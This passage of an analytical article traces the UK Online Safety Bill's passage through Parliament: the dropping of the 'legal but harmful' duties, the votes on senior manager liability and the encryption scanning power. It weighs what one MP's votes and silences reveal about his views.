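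Carnegie UK replied that the adult duties did not require companies to remove any lawful content. Both sides could be right, since Carnegie was describing the bill's text and the critics were predicting how companies would behave. But companies probably had a stronger incentive to delete too much under the illegal content duties, which required them to judge whether a post broke the law, and nobody proposed dropping those duties.

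Damian Collins took a position between the two. At second reading he said the law should drop the phrase "legal but harmful" and regulate content according to existing offences, using case law to set the threshold. His example was the racist abuse of England footballers after the 2021 European Championship final. Courts had sentenced people for it, so companies and users could see what counted as an offence.

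Three months later Collins was the minister and had to defend the duties as they stood. According to Parallel Parliament, he told MPs that the Bill "does not require platforms to restrict legal speech" and that Ofcom could not order them to do so. Companies would have to be open about their policies on, for example, content promoting self-harm or eating disorders. He also said the phrase "legal but harmful" had caused much of the confusion.

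The government dropped the duties that autumn, under a new Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan. It published draft amendments on 30 November 2022 and formally tabled them on 7 December, according to Carnegie UK. Between those dates, the Commons voted by 312 to 217 to send parts of the Bill back to committee, according to TheyWorkForYou, a website that records MPs' votes. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (First sitting)* (2022) shows that the new committee, which included Collins, first met on 13 December.

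In place of the duties, the largest platforms would have to give adults tools they could switch on to see less of certain lawful content, such as material encouraging suicide. Companies would also have to enforce their own terms of service. Ministers called these two requirements and the duties on illegal content a "triple shield".

Caroline Dinenage, who had held the brief after Warman, told the Commons on 17 January 2023, in the debate reproduced by Streetguide, that the shield that replaced the old duties protected vulnerable adults less well and created a "cliff edge" at 18. Labour's Richard Burgon described a constituent, Joe Nihill, who took his own life at 23 after viewing suicide content online.

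Dinenage also questioned the comparison between online and offline life, which Warman had called the policy's guiding principle. She said "the two worlds are fundamentally different". Not everyone in the street encourages a young person's eating disorder, but an algorithm can surround her with people who do. This is a good objection to relying only on the criminal law, because the harm comes from repetition.

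Warman made no known comment on the removal of the duties. The removal addressed the public worry about free speech that he had described in January 2022, but he had asked then for better communication, not a change to the text. He may have welcomed the removal or shared Dinenage's doubts.

Warman did vote on the filtering tools that replaced the duties. Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party proposed amendment 43, which would have turned the tools on by default, so that adults who wanted to see the content would have to switch them off. She argued that the safest option should be the default. Warman voted against the amendment, which the Commons rejected by 316 votes to 236, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Online Safety Bill Report Stage* (2023).

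His vote against the amendment is the closest thing to a recorded opinion from him on the subject after 2021, but it is weak evidence. No Conservative voted for the amendment and 310 voted against, so the party almost certainly whipped the vote. Davis and Afriyie voted against it, but so did Miriam Cates, who was campaigning for tougher penalties on technology companies. An MP could have voted this way while thinking the Bill too strict, thinking it too weak, or having no strong view.

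Labour also wanted Ofcom to set minimum standards for companies' terms, because otherwise a platform could weaken its own rules overnight. MPs rejected the proposal by 310 votes to 242, as the Labour MP Valerie Vaz records in *Online Safety Bill Remaining Stages*.

### Senior manager liability

In April 2022 Dorries promised that criminal penalties for managers would take effect within weeks of the Bill becoming law. But the offences still covered only how managers dealt with Ofcom, and Jeremy Wright, the former Culture Secretary, thought this too limited.

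Labour's Margaret Hodge tried to widen liability on 5 December 2022. Her new clause 17 would have let Ofcom use its enforcement powers against individual directors and managers who were responsible for their company breaking any enforceable requirement. MPs rejected it by 311 votes to 237. TheyWorkForYou's *Online Safety Bill Report Stage* (2022) lists Warman among the 311 who voted against it, all Conservatives.

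Six weeks later the government faced a Conservative rebellion on the same subject. Cates and Bill Cash, a veteran backbencher, had tabled new clause 2, which would have made it a crime for a company to break its duties to protect children. A senior manager who had consented to the breach, connived in it or allowed it through neglect would also have been guilty, and could have gone to prison for up to two years.

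Cash argued that "we must be able to threaten tech bosses with jail". Andrea Leadsom, a former City minister, answered the worry that the clause would scare off executives and investors. She said people had made the same prediction when the government introduced criminal liability for senior bankers after the financial crisis, and it had proved wrong. She expected few prosecutions, but wanted managers to think about children as well as business targets when they woke up each morning.

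Other Conservatives agreed with the aim but not the wording. Wright said the clause would make any breach a crime, however small, including a failure to write clear terms of service. He also thought the offence would be hard to prosecute, because the duties required companies to take "proportionate" measures and a prosecutor would have to prove that a manager had got that judgement badly wrong. The threat would either be empty or lead nervous managers to take down too much content. Wright suggested punishing managers only for serious or persistent breaches, or for ignoring a formal notice from Ofcom.

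Collins's Joint Committee had recommended criminal liability, but he worried that courts and Ofcom might reach different verdicts on the same company. Dinenage sympathised with the clause but did not want to make Britain a less attractive place to build a digital business.

The new clause was also in tension with free speech, which few of the rebels discussed. Tim Loughton, a former children's minister, said one briefing had warned that the clause would lead companies to filter posts before they appeared. He thought that "would be a good thing". Conservatives who had attacked the adult duties for encouraging excessive deletion are unlikely to have agreed, though the new clause concerned only children's safety.

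The government conceded before the debate on 17 January. It promised to amend the Bill in the Lords to cover managers who had "consented or connived in ignoring enforceable requirements" and so risked serious harm to children. Cates and Cash then withdrew their clause without a vote. Cash thanked "the 51 MPs who stood firm" and said that results usually came only "when you have the numbers".

Enders Analysis's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a note from a media research firm, called the new liability "practically unworkable". It said the supporters' precedents, including the one from financial services, were faulty, and that the Irish law they admired involved many steps before any criminal penalty. The final Act partly met this objection by tying the offence to Ofcom's enforcement notices, which is close to Wright's suggestion. Failure to comply with a notice is easier to prove than a breach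 of a general duty, and the notice gives a company the chance to put things right before anyone faces prosecution.

It is unclear whether Warman was one of the 51, because Hansard prints the text of an amendment but not all the names of those who signed it, and this one never came to a vote.

Warman voted against Hodge's clause, but he could have supported the Cates and Cash clause without contradicting himself. Hodge's clause applied to every enforceable requirement and relied on Ofcom's powers, while the Cates and Cash clause created a crime and covered only children's safety. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones was therefore wrong when she told the Commons that the two were the same "word for word".

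Leadsom, Hayes and Natalie Elphicke, the MP for Dover, all voted against Hodge's proposal in December but spoke in favour of the Cates and Cash clause in January. Elphicke even said that Hodge's speech had persuaded her. Warman's vote on 5 December therefore shows that he followed his party, but it is weak evidence of what he thought about jailing executives. His answers as a minister don't make his view much clearer, because their emphasis shifted between 2020 and 2021.

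### Encryption

The government's new clause 11, which the Commons debated on 5 December 2022, rewrote an existing power for Ofcom to make companies look for terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. As Hansard sets it out, the power would work like this for a messaging service:

1. Ofcom decides that a notice is "necessary and proportionate", after considering factors listed elsewhere in the Bill.
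2. It sends the company a warning notice.
3. It can then order the company to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material and take it down, or to prevent people from encountering it. This covers private messages as well as public posts. For terrorist content, it covers public posts only.
4. It can also order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain technology for dealing with child sexual abuse material, which must meet standards published by the government.

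The power to require prevention was new, and so was the power to order a company to try to make a suitable tool. The second power meant Ofcom could act even when no such tool existed.

The clause does not mention encryption, but to obey such an order, an encrypted service would probably have to give up end-to-end encryption or check each message on the user's phone before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning.

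In an open letter in April 2023, WhatsApp, Signal and other messaging services argued that scanning everyone's messages would amount to mass surveillance and defeat the purpose of encryption. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its service. Critics also feared that governments would ask for more, because a scanner built to find one kind of image can be adapted to find others. Supporters of the scanning power replied that encryption lets abusers share images of children where no company can detect them, and that a law that didn't address this would miss some of the worst crimes online.

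On 6 September 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, said Ofcom could require scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Some newspapers reported this as a retreat, but ministers said the policy had not changed. The clause already required accredited technology, which supported their claim. The statement reassured companies about what Ofcom would do soon but left the "best endeavours" power in place.

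The power is now section 121 of the Act. In December 2024 Ofcom began consulting on accuracy standards for scanning tools. Until the government approves such standards, no tool can be accredited and Ofcom cannot order a company to use one. It is unclear whether Ofcom had got beyond this stage by December 2026.

There is no known statement by Warman on encryption and the Bill, either from his time as a minister or afterwards. He was responsible for cyber security for nineteen months, so he very likely knew the arguments, but that doesn't show which of them he accepted.

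### The rest of his votes, and the debates he missed

TheyWorkForYou also records Warman voting twice on 12 July 2022, when he was a minister again. He voted No in all four divisions below.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2022 | Amendment 187: make human trafficking a priority offence | 228 | 285 |
| 12 July 2022 | Amendment 31: change how Parliament approves certain regulations | 186 | 279 |
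| 5 December 2022 | New clause 17: make directors answerable to Ofcom | 237 | 311 |
| 17 January 2023 | Amendment 43: turn adults' filtering tools on by default | 236 | 316 |

No Conservative voted for any of these proposals. In July Warman was a minister bound by collective responsibility, so he had no real choice about how to vote. He was a backbencher by the later votes and could have rebelled, though not without some consequences.

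The trafficking vote shows how little a whipped vote can reveal about an MP's own views. Theresa May, the former prime minister, joined Warman in voting against amendment 187. Six months later she thanked ministers for discussing with her how to make modern slavery a priority offence, and the government promised to strengthen the Bill on modern slavery. She can't have opposed the idea in July, so she was probably unwilling to support an opposition amendment or preferred to press ministers in private.

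Warman's silence in the debates is also weak evidence of his position, because speaking time was short. At second reading, which passed without a vote, Dorries warned at the start that there might be only ten minutes left for other speeches. In January 2023, so many MPs wanted to speak that the Deputy Speaker first asked them to take six or seven minutes each, then imposed a five-minute limit.

The list that shows no speech by Warman at the earlier stages covers only culture department debates. It would not show whether he spoke in the final debate on 12 September 2023, which Paul Scully opened as a minister in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
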